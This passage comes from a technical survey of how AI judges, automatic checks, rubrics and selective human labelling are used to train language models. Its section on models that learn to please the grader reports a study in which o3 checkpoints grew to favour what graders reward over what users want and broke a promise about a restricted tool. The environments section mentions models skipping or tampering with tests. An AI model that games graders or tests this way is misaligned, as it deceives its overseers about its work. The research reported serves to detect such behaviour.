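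PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human label on 78 percent of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73 to 77 percent rate at which people agree with one another, but the comparison somewhat favors the AI judge because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human rater had been confident. On held-out human preferences for summaries, the reward model trained on human labels was right 79 percent of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 74 percent. The language models trained with the two reward models were still equally good, so a reward model's accuracy doesn't reliably predict the quality of the resulting language model. Adding AI labels to the human ones brought no improvement.

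These results are for a small model on fairly simple tasks. The team also still used 3,000 to 4,000 human labels per task to choose the wording of the judge's instructions. A more detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning raised agreement on summaries from 76 to 78 percent, and people preferred the model trained on those labels 59 percent of the time. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed prompt cut agreement to 70 percent.

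Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model. The judge rated every answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and they took the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

The judge scores the current model's answers directly, so training doesn't rely on old labels that become outdated as the model changes. People preferred the resulting summaries 60 percent of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model built using the same judge, or 56 percent after correcting for length. However, the developer must run the judge on every answer throughout training.

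### Preference pairs without a judge

A developer can also avoid judging by making pairs in which one answer is probably better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by taking the preferred answer from one small model and the rejected answer from an even smaller one. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality, the delta, even when neither answer is as good as its own. Preference training on such a pair would then help even though imitating the preferred answer would be useless or harmful.

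They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, used an average of 5.9. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two, it used 81, making nearly every word a heading, because the pairs had taught it to use more headings but not how many.

The larger test started from the Tülu 3 recipe, in which strong models answer about 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers, with the scoring alone costing around $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and always labeled the larger model's answer as the better one. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. When they had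 GPT-4o judge the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5 percent of the time.

A simplified case helps explain why this can work. Represent each model as a direction, and measure its quality by the cosine of its angle to the ideal direction: $\alpha_0$ for the model in training, $\alpha_c$ for the source of preferred answers and $\alpha_r$ for the source of rejected ones. Preference training moves the model towards the better source and away from the worse. For a small step, its own cosine improves in proportion to

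$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the sources' errors line up with the model's existing errors. Only the difference between the sources appears in the useful part, so both can be poor. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors rarely line up, which keeps $\epsilon$ small. The factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ also means that the same pair of sources helps less as the model improves. With a difference of 0.2, the useful part is 0.128 for a model at 0.6 and only about 0.02 for one at 0.95.

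The choice of models to pair matters a lot. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the student worse, perhaps because both answers were much better than its own and DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports weak results from some single pairs of models. Preferring Qwen3 4B's answers to those of the 0.6B version raised a small Qwen2 model's benchmark average by 0.15 points, and using the 32B version instead raised it by 0.17. The preference mix made for OLMo 2 1B raised it by 3.18 points. So matching Tülu 3 seems to depend on choosing the pair well, and other pairs may not do as well.

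The method can help once imitation stops working. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their Olmo 3 reasoning model worse, but that pairing the same kind of text with much poorer answers gave a useful signal.

People still have to choose the prompts and the models and test whether the supposedly better answers really are better. Size is a fair guide to which model does arithmetic more reliably, but a much weaker guide to which one has the tone users want or refuses the right requests.

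### Automatic checks and training environments

A program can check some answers without a judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a final stage after SFT and preference training. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, relied on such rewards far more heavily to train long chains of reasoning.

Suppose the prompt is a word problem: pens cost $4 for three, so how much do 15 cost? The developer stores the answer, 20, and tells the model to put its final answer in a fixed format. A program extracts the number and gives a reward of 1 if it equals 20 and 0 otherwise. The model writes, say, eight solutions, of which three are right. In the algorithm DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), each solution's reward becomes

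$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The right solutions get about +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second less likely, including all the reasoning that led to each.

If all eight attempts at a problem are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time. Developers therefore have to match the difficulty of their problems to the current model, and adjust it as the model improves.

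For code, the check is a set of tests. Suppose a model is asked for a function that returns the median of a list, and the tests run it on (3, 1, 2), which should give 2, and on (5), which should give 5. A function that sorts the list and returns the element at the middle position passes both tests. But it returns 3 for (4, 1, 3, 2), whose median is 2.5. If the developer forgot to test a list of even length, training would reward the faulty function as much as a correct one.

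Tasks with many steps need a training environment, which usually consists of a starting state (such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it), an instruction, some tools, and a program that checks the result. The model reads files, edits them and runs commands, perhaps hundreds of times. The checker then runs tests that the model cannot see or change, because tampering with the tests may otherwise be easier than fixing the bug. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as skipped.

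A reward given only at the end of a task provides little information about which of several hundred steps went wrong. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, describes how the coding company Cursor dealt with this when it trained its Composer 2.5 model. A judge model checked each attempt against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. Composer was then trained to behave without the hint more like it did with the hint. Cursor combined this with other training signals, such as whether the code was correct, so a single training run can use both an AI judge and automatic checks.

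Automatic checks still need people to find or write the problems, confirm that the stored answers are right, and look for ways a model could pass without solving the problem. This work takes more skill than comparing two chatbot answers, but a good problem can be used for many attempts and often for several generations of models. A check that looks only at the final answer gives full reward to a wrong derivation that happens to reach the right one, and automatic checks can't judge qualities such as whether a letter of condolence is kind.

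### Rubrics

Rubrics extend the idea of a check to answers that no program can verify. A person or a model writes criteria for one particular prompt, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each of them. Take the question of why a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one on the same winter day:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that both railings are at the same temperature | 5 | yes | no |
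| Explains that metal draws heat from the hand faster | 4 | yes | yes |
| Gives another everyday example | 1 | no | yes |
| Claims that the metal really is colder | −2 | no | yes |

One simple score adds the weights of the criteria that apply and divides by the highest total possible:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the judge marks criterion $j$ as true of the answer and 0 if not. Answer A scores 9/10 = 0.9, and answer B scores (4 + 1 − 2)/10 = 0.3. Reinforcement learning can then use the score like any other reward.

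The weights are also judgements. An answer that said only that both railings were at the same temperature would score 0.5 and beat B without explaining anything, and someone has to decide whether that ranking is right.

Models now write many rubrics themselves. In one prompt that Lambert reproduces, a model receives a science question and an ideal answer and produces 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes. Lambert says that training with rubrics has meaningfully improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. People may still supply the ideal answer and check that the criteria reward what matters, and some developers pay specialists to write whole rubrics. Anyone can read a rubric and object to a specific criterion, which they can't do with a reward model because the standard it learns from thousands of choices is never written down.

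### What an AI label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labelling a pair of summaries would cost 6 cents with GPT-4 and 67 cents with a human rater at Google Cloud's listed rates. The GPT-4 figure covers two judgements per pair, each using 830 tokens of input at 3 cents per thousand and 61 tokens of output at 6 cents per thousand. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the process or training the raters.

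The cost gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. At one cent each, relabelling all 1.4 million of Llama 2's comparisons would cost about $14,000.

The price of a given level of AI ability is also falling quickly. The research group Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score on tests of mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches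 a score. Two years later, the decline slows to about fivefold a year.

Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the quality-adjusted prices AI companies charge per token fell by about half each year, but that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens. A developer can therefore expect to pay far less for a judge that only has to be as good as last year's, but may save nothing if it wants the newest model to reason at length about every answer.

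Even so, cheap AI labels change the choice between feedback and curation. People write a principle, test or rubric once and a computer applies it as often as needed, as with a filter for pretraining text. Feedback is as expensive as before only where a person has to look at each answer. Price per label is still a poor measure of value, so experiments comparing human and synthetic data are more informative when they spend the same amount on each than when they use the same number of labels.

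### Errors that the judge makes every time

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but biased. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users would prefer a blunter style. With $n$ independent labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias and $s^2$ the variance of a single label. If people are unbiased and evenly split, $s^2$ is 0.25, and 25 human labels give an expected squared error of 0.01. An AI judge that is always 10 percentage points off has the same error after one label and after a million. It is the better buy if the developer can afford only a few human labels, and the worse one after that. Human raters have shared biases of their own, of course, so the advantage is smaller than this example suggests.

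Position bias is the easiest to measure. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries to the judge twice, reversing the order the second time. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times in 18 percent of pairs, nearly always the first. The smallest PaLM 2 model did so in 56 percent of pairs, nearly always choosing the second. To correct for this, they averaged the two judgements, which doubles the cost of labelling. A judge that chose only by position would then produce a tie, which adds no information to the reward model's training but doesn't distort it.

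Averaging the judgments from both orders does not correct a bias toward longer answers, because swapping the order does not change their length. In the Reddit experiment, the SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human ones. Correcting for length removed more than half of each model's lead over the SFT model. Length was therefore a problem with both kinds of label, and using AI labels did not make it noticeably worse. Developers can estimate the result at equal length, as Lee and colleagues did, or penalise length during training.

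Lambert notes that language models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. If a developer uses one model both to write answers and to judge them, the scores partly measure how closely an answer resembles what the judge would write. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps little. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five reasoned judgements, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging 16 lowered agreement with people from 78 percent to between 73 and 76. They had to add randomness to get 16 different judgements, and averaging did not make up for the harm the randomness caused. Using 4 judgements instead of 16 made almost no difference.

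Using several different judges works better, provided they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If they are all right or all wrong together in half of cases, and independent in the rest, the figure drops to about 85 percent. Models from different companies are often trained on much the same web pages, and sometimes on one another's answers, so their errors probably overlap a good deal.

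Earlier human labels also influence AI judges. The model that revised its answers in Constitutional AI had first learned helpfulness from crowdworkers, so their mistakes could pass into its revisions. A written principle can sometimes correct an inherited fault. Anthropic's assistant had learned to be evasive from older human labels, and the model trained with the constitution was almost never evasive, but someone had to notice the fault first. This may be one reason that, according to Lambert, leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage even though academic experiments find AI labels about as good.

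Human audits are the most direct protection against all of these biases. If a developer has people relabel 400 randomly chosen pairs and they agree with the judge on 80 percent, the true agreement rate is probably within 4 points of that. At Lambert's prices, the audit costs between $400 and $4,000. Agreement may be much lower on pairs where the judge chose the longer answer or one it wrote itself, so it makes sense to check those separately. Audits also need better raters than ordinary labelling. If two crowdworkers agree only 75 percent of the time, a judge that agrees with them 75 percent of the time may be excellent or may have copied their mistakes. For fields such as medicine and law, Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard.

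### Models that learn to please the grader

Position and length biases are faults in the judge, but training against any judge can also change the aims of the model being trained. The model may learn to work out what the judge rewards and do that. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the judge rewards the right thing.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The team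 then gave both copies coding tasks and calculated

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader wants it}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{user wants it})$$

If the copies use comprehensions 80 and 30 percent of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties' preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the user's preference has a negative gap. The two parties need to disagree because a model told only that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too.

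The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from earlier to later versions. It stayed small when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved. The model's honesty also came to depend more on the grader. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

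To check the measurement, the researchers trained three models to defer to users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model deferred to. For a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The main result comes from one training run, and mostly from preferences about coding style, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is in finished products.

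A panel of judges that make different mistakes can be more accurate than a single judge, which gives the model fewer ways to earn a high score with a bad answer. Repeated votes by one judge may not help, since they can lower its accuracy. Neither method discourages the model from aiming for the grader's approval, and nor would going back to human raters, since a person who scores answers is also a grader. A developer can keep some tests and judges out of training and watch for scores that rise only on the training grader. Human audits help when the model can't tell it is being checked, but a model that recognises an audit may behave well until the audit ends. Højmark and colleagues therefore want developers to test for reward-seeking in intermediate versions during training, as well as in the released model.

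## Getting more from each human judgement

AI judges agree with people on most comparisons, so a developer that pays people to label every comparison is mostly paying for labels a model would also have chosen. It would cost less to have people label only the comparisons the model gets wrong, but the developer can't identify those without human labels.

### Finding the labels a model got wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed a way to guess. (The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback.) A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair of answers, following a description of the task and the user's criteria. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and then uses it to score the same pairs again:

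$$\Delta = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer GPT-4o preferred. Most of GPT-4o's labels are right, so the reward model mainly learns the patterns behind those. A wrong label tends to go against these patterns, so its $\Delta$ is usually small or negative. Sorted from highest to lowest, the $\Delta$ values fall steeply, level off and then fall steeply again. Xu and colleagues call the first bend the elbow and the second the knee.

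Suppose the elbow is at 3 and the knee at 0.5. The developer trusts the labels above 3 and reverses those below −3 without human review, because the reward model contradicts them as strongly as it supports the trusted ones. People check labels from just above −3 upward until that round's budget runs out. The developer then trains a new reward model on the human-checked pairs and on AI-labelled pairs from well above the knee, repeating each human-checked pair four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh them. The new reward model scores everything again, the curve changes, and people check another batch. After the last round, the reward model labels the whole collection.

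Xu and colleagues tested this on 161,000 of Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH-RLHF) and 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries (TL;DR). They ran the loop on a random quarter of each collection, using about 9,700 human labels for dialogue (6 percent of the full collection) and 6,500 for summaries (7 percent). Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent for dialogue and from 78.8 to 88.0 percent for summaries.

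Xu and colleagues describe this as matching full human labelling, based on two comparisons. In the first, the reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as ones trained on every human label. For the second, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no human judges, compare each model's answers with those of the SFT model.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue: wins against SFT | Summaries: wins against SFT |
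|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

How the developer uses the corrections matters as much as having them. In a test on dialogue that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy from 75.0 to 75.7 percent. Adding human labels without the method's other two steps gave 75.8 percent. The full method, which also repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful AI labels, reached 87.7 percent.

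These tests used stored labels in place of human raters, and Xu and colleagues had edited those labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed the labels that disagreed with its predictions, which were 25 percent of the dialogue labels and 20 percent of the summary labels. They did this because both collections are known to contain many mistakes, and DPO did better on the edited labels than on the originals (55.7 against 51.0 percent for dialogue). But the editing also replaced labels that are hard for a reward model to predict with ones that are easy, and RLTHF depends on a reward model's predictions. Real raters would probably make many of their mistakes on the pairs that RLTHF sends them. The 6 to 7 percent is therefore best read as what the method needs when its raters are unusually consistent.

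### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

RLTHF looks for errors in existing labels. Active selection instead tries to work out, before anyone has labelled a pair, how much a label would teach the reward model. A common approach is to give the reward model several output layers, called heads, that start from different random values. The heads come to agree where the data settle the matter and often differ elsewhere. If head $k$ of $K$ gives answer A a probability $p_k$ of beating answer B, and $\bar p$ is the average over the heads, the expected information from one label is

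$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about what the rater will choose. The second is the part that would remain even if the developer knew which head was right. Take a prompt asking whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative, with four heads and invented probabilities:

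| Candidate pair | What the heads predict | Variance | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" or a blank answer | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 bits |
| "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |
| "Positive" or "Neutral" | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The outcome of the second pair is maximally uncertain, but paying for a label on it wastes money because the rater's choice will be close to random. A label on the third pair shows which heads' predictions are more reliable.

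The last two pairs come from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which selects by variance. In this Google DeepMind system, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the system picks the pair for which predictions vary most across 100 heads. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 human choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it did as well as ordinary RLHF with 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers.

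Selecting which pairs to label explains only part of the improvement, because the same system with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than ordinary RLHF. Its labels were always about the current model, and a small constant added to every training signal prevented the mid-training collapse seen in earlier systems of this kind. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million human choices with their system would match a billion with ordinary RLHF. That projection extends the curve for ordinary RLHF to 5,000 times as many labels as they tried, so the tenfold saving deserves far more weight than the thousandfold one.

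Choosing the most doubtful pairs can backfire when there is no separate reward model to train. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 models answer each prompt and compared ways of picking two of the answers, with a language model as the judge. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome raised a DPO-trained model's average over four benchmarks by 1.6 points, while picking at random raised it by 4.6. One of their own methods, which raised it by 12.0, picks the pair that maximises

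$$\big(r(y) + c\,u(y)\big) - \big(r(y') - c\,u(y')\big)$$

where $r$ is the predicted score, $u$ is how much the heads differ about it, and $c$ sets how much that counts. This is the largest gap in quality that the developer can still consider plausible. Suppose three answers score 3 ± 0.5, 2 ± 2 and 0 ± 0.5. The method compares the second with the third, whose gap could be as large as 4.5. A method that looks only for doubt compares the first two, since either could turn out better.

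DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by this method or a similar one than with 60,000 random pairs. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that DPO learns from differences in quality. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs, and random selection already worked well for them.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), however, found that selecting pairs gave little or no consistent advantage over random pairs across models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers chose prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then pairs with the largest gap in DPO score, and used AI judges to label them. In one harmlessness test with GPT-5 mini as judge, a small Qwen model beat its SFT version 85 percent of the time after training on random pairs and 66 percent after training on selected ones. Selection did help when training was unstable. Gemma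 2B lost much of its general ability in some runs on random pairs, and selection mostly prevented this.

The two studies' results may differ because their answers came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's, whereas all of Oh and colleagues' candidates came from the model in training, where large gaps between answers are rarer. If so, a developer should first check how varied its answers are, because no selection method can find large gaps among similar answers.

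Oh and colleagues also object to the extra computing time. Selection lengthened each cycle of labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181, which adds about 14 cents at an assumed $3 an hour for the GPU. That is a lot compared with an AI label at under a cent, but not compared with a human label at $1 or more. Generating answers from 30 models for every prompt is a larger expense, and Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge it.

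The selection studies so far used simulated raters. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports a test at Google with real experts, though they classified unsafe advertisements instead of comparing answers. A model labelled a large set of ads, and software grouped similar ones together. Experts then judged pairs of very similar ads that the model had labelled differently. After five or six rounds, a 3.25-billion-parameter model trained on 250 to 450 expert examples agreed with experts better than one trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on an easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model did no better with the expert examples than with the crowdsourced labels.

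The experiment changed both how examples were chosen and who labelled them, since experts labelled the selected examples and crowdworkers labelled the others. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so some of the gain surely came from better labels. Having experts label a few hundred randomly chosen examples would have separated the two effects. Krause and Chang say that the method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when agreement among the experts is above 0.8.

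### Sending each item to a person or a model

Routing is the choice of who labels each item. Suppose the model would be wrong with probability $e$ and the person with probability $h$, a wrong label costs the developer $L$, and the two labels cost $c_m$ and $c_h$. Asking the person pays off when

$$(e - h)\,L > c_h - c_m$$

If a human label costs $2, an AI label costs a cent and a mistake costs $10, a human label is worth buying only when the model is about 20 percentage points more likely to be wrong than the person. A crowdworker who is wrong 24.5 percent of the time is worth paying only for items where the model is wrong at least 44 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. A specialist who is wrong 5 percent of the time is worth paying once the model is wrong a quarter of the time. Routing is therefore a stronger reason to hire a few good raters than many cheap ones.

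In practice, $L$ is hard to estimate because one wrong label rarely has a visible effect on the trained model. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead predicted the quality of the whole dataset. They collected both human and AI labels for about 10,000 comparisons and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They used the results to build a second model that predicts a reward model's performance from the kinds of prompts people labelled, then searched for the mixture with the best prediction. Reward models trained on the mixtures this search chose scored 7 to 13 percent higher on RewardBench, a test for reward models, than those trained on human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern. Building the predictor requires paying for both kinds of label, so the method saves money only if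 the same pattern holds on new data. It did on the other datasets they tried, although they simulated the collection of human labels there too.

An item can teach the model a lot even if the model would have got it right. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) describes a system that scores each item on how much it would teach the model and how likely the model is to get it wrong, then sends people the items for which the product of the two scores is highest. It gives the teaching score less weight as labelling goes on, because choosing informative items helps most when the model has learned from only a few labels. In tests on three classification tasks, the system beat the best earlier method by 0.5 to 4.9 percent on average, and most of the benefit came from sending people the likely errors.

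Newer routing methods try to guarantee a limit on errors. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, sort items by uncertainty and send the easiest to a fast model, the middle group to a slower reasoning model and the hardest to human experts. They set the two cut-offs so that, with high probability, the overall error rate stays below a chosen limit. This cut labelling costs by 78.5 percent on common benchmarks. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) reports that choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article saved about 42 percent of the cost of expert labels. Using GPT-4o alone saved 14 percent and Claude alone 8 percent, so the two models were evidently good at different articles. These guarantees cover only the average error rate, so the 500 errors that a 5 percent limit allows on 10,000 items could all be on medical questions.

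The largest published example with real human raters is *Skywork-Reward-V2* by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), which used a small set of human labels to guide the labelling of millions of pairs. People checked a "gold" set, and the current reward model was tested on it. If the reward model gave the right answer in a gold pair a probability $p$, the system retrieved $k$ similar unchecked pairs for labelling:

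$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Eight more pairs were retrieved for each pair the reward model got wrong, three for a pair it got right with a probability of 0.7, and one for a pair it got right with a probability of 0.95. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. A second stage processed tens of millions more without human involvement, using agreement with the reward models to decide which to keep.

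Liu and colleagues kept 26 million pairs and trained a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters on them. It averaged 75.2 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that human labels can guide much larger amounts of AI labelling. It doesn't show what percentage was saved, since nobody could afford to have people label 26 million pairs for comparison.

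### Helping raters find errors

The methods above reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't help when raters can't tell which answer is better. Liu and colleagues let their raters use search engines and language models, but left the final decision to the rater. Raters had to look up factual claims and test code by running it.

A model can also write a critique that points to possible errors for the rater to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found that people reviewing summaries noticed about 50 percent more flaws when they could read such critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to critique code. Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, so the team knew where they were. The model caught more of these bugs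 than paid human reviewers did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the human check was still useful. Newer models are presumably better critics, but false alarms remain a problem when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a serious error, and a critic flags 80 percent of the bad answers and 20 percent of the good ones. It raises 26 alarms, of which 18 are false. Raters who check every alarm lose much of the time the critic was meant to save, and if they trust it without checking, the developer is paying human raters for AI labels.

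Asghari and colleagues suggest combining critiques with active selection. A person would check a model's written reasons for preferring one answer, and the system would choose which reasons the person checks. They leave testing this to future work.

### What the simulations leave out

Asghari and colleagues simulated human raters with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. This simulator is much larger than the model being trained, which makes its preferences hard to imitate. But it picks between answers at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the system's own reward model is based on the same formula. The simulation therefore leaves out any human behaviour the formula doesn't describe, such as tiredness or lasting differences between raters.

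Replaying stored labels understates the work that selective labelling takes. The original raters saw a mix of easy and hard pairs, whereas selective labelling would give raters only hard ones. Hard pairs take longer and produce more disagreement, so 6 percent of the labels would take more than 6 percent of the work. The saving would probably still be large. Labelling the whole dialogue collection at $1 per label would cost $161,000, while RLTHF's 9,700 labels at $3 each, plus at most $1,600 for AI labels, would cost about $31,000.

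Calendar time may be a tighter limit than money. A system that updates after every 64 choices needs more than 300 rounds to collect 20,000. That works if a team of raters is always online, but at one round a day it would take most of a year. RLTHF's six or seven rounds fit the weekly deliveries of an ordinary contract much better. Xu and colleagues found that labelling in several rounds beat labelling everything at once by up to 4.2 points, but that very small batches brought no clear benefit. They recommend about two rounds. Reusing old labels can also reduce the number of new ones needed. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, mix stored comparisons into each round of new ones and prove that, under their assumptions, this takes fewer new labels than starting without them.

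Confident errors are the hardest problem for selective labelling. Suppose the model that writes the first labels almost always prefers the longer answer. The reward model learns this preference, so pairs in which the longer answer is worse get a high $\Delta$, and RLTHF keeps them as trusted examples for the next round. The few labels that favour a shorter answer look like mistakes. RLTHF sends some of them to people, who may confirm them, but it reverses the most extreme ones without human review. Users also check some of the labels RLTHF trusts most, but they see less than 0.1 percent of the data. That is enough to notice that the model has misunderstood the task, but not enough to find a bias that affects one pair in twenty.

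Such errors are common in some tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested whether a labelling model's confidence could be used to decide which items to pass on. When the model was at least 90 percent confident, its labels reached the target accuracy of 85 percent on only 6 of 14 tasks. These labels were right 97.5 percent of the time for figurative language but only 61.1 percent for predicting toxicity.

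Random audits, which guard against a biased AI judge, help here too if they include pairs the model is sure about. If 5 percent of 80,000 trusted labels are wrong, selective labelling may never show those 4,000 errors to a rater. A random check of 400 labels would find about 20 errors, which is often enough to see what they have in common. Raters will agree with the model on most of these checks, so the method will look less efficient, but without them the developer can't tell whether the labels people didn't review are accurate.

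## How human preferences are built into pretraining data

Selective labelling makes a limited supply of human judgements cover more comparisons. Data curation also uses human judgements but stretches them much further, because each label affects millions of tokens. A developer labels a sample of web pages, trains a small classifier on the labels, and uses it to score every page in a corpus too large for people to read. The developer then removes the low-scoring text, gives it less weight, tags it, rewrites it or adds new text beside it.

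### How a quality filter is made

FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, is a well-documented example. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues made it from FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. They first had Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of 460,000 randomly chosen pages on a scale from 0 to 5. A page earned one point for having some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements. It earned a second for addressing education, even in a superficial or disorganised way, and a third for introducing key ideas from school curricula in a form fit for teaching. The researchers told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

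Llama 3 70B is too slow to read 15 trillion tokens, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its scores. An embedding model with 110 million parameters turns each page $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, and the classifier computes

$$s(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

They left the embedding model as it was and fitted only $w$ and $b$, using 410,000 of the labelled pages and keeping the other 50,000 for testing. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 GPUs. They kept every page whose score rounded to 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

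They tested the filtering by training 1.7-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens of each collection. The filtered text raised scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and from 46 to 57 percent on ARC, a set of science exam questions.

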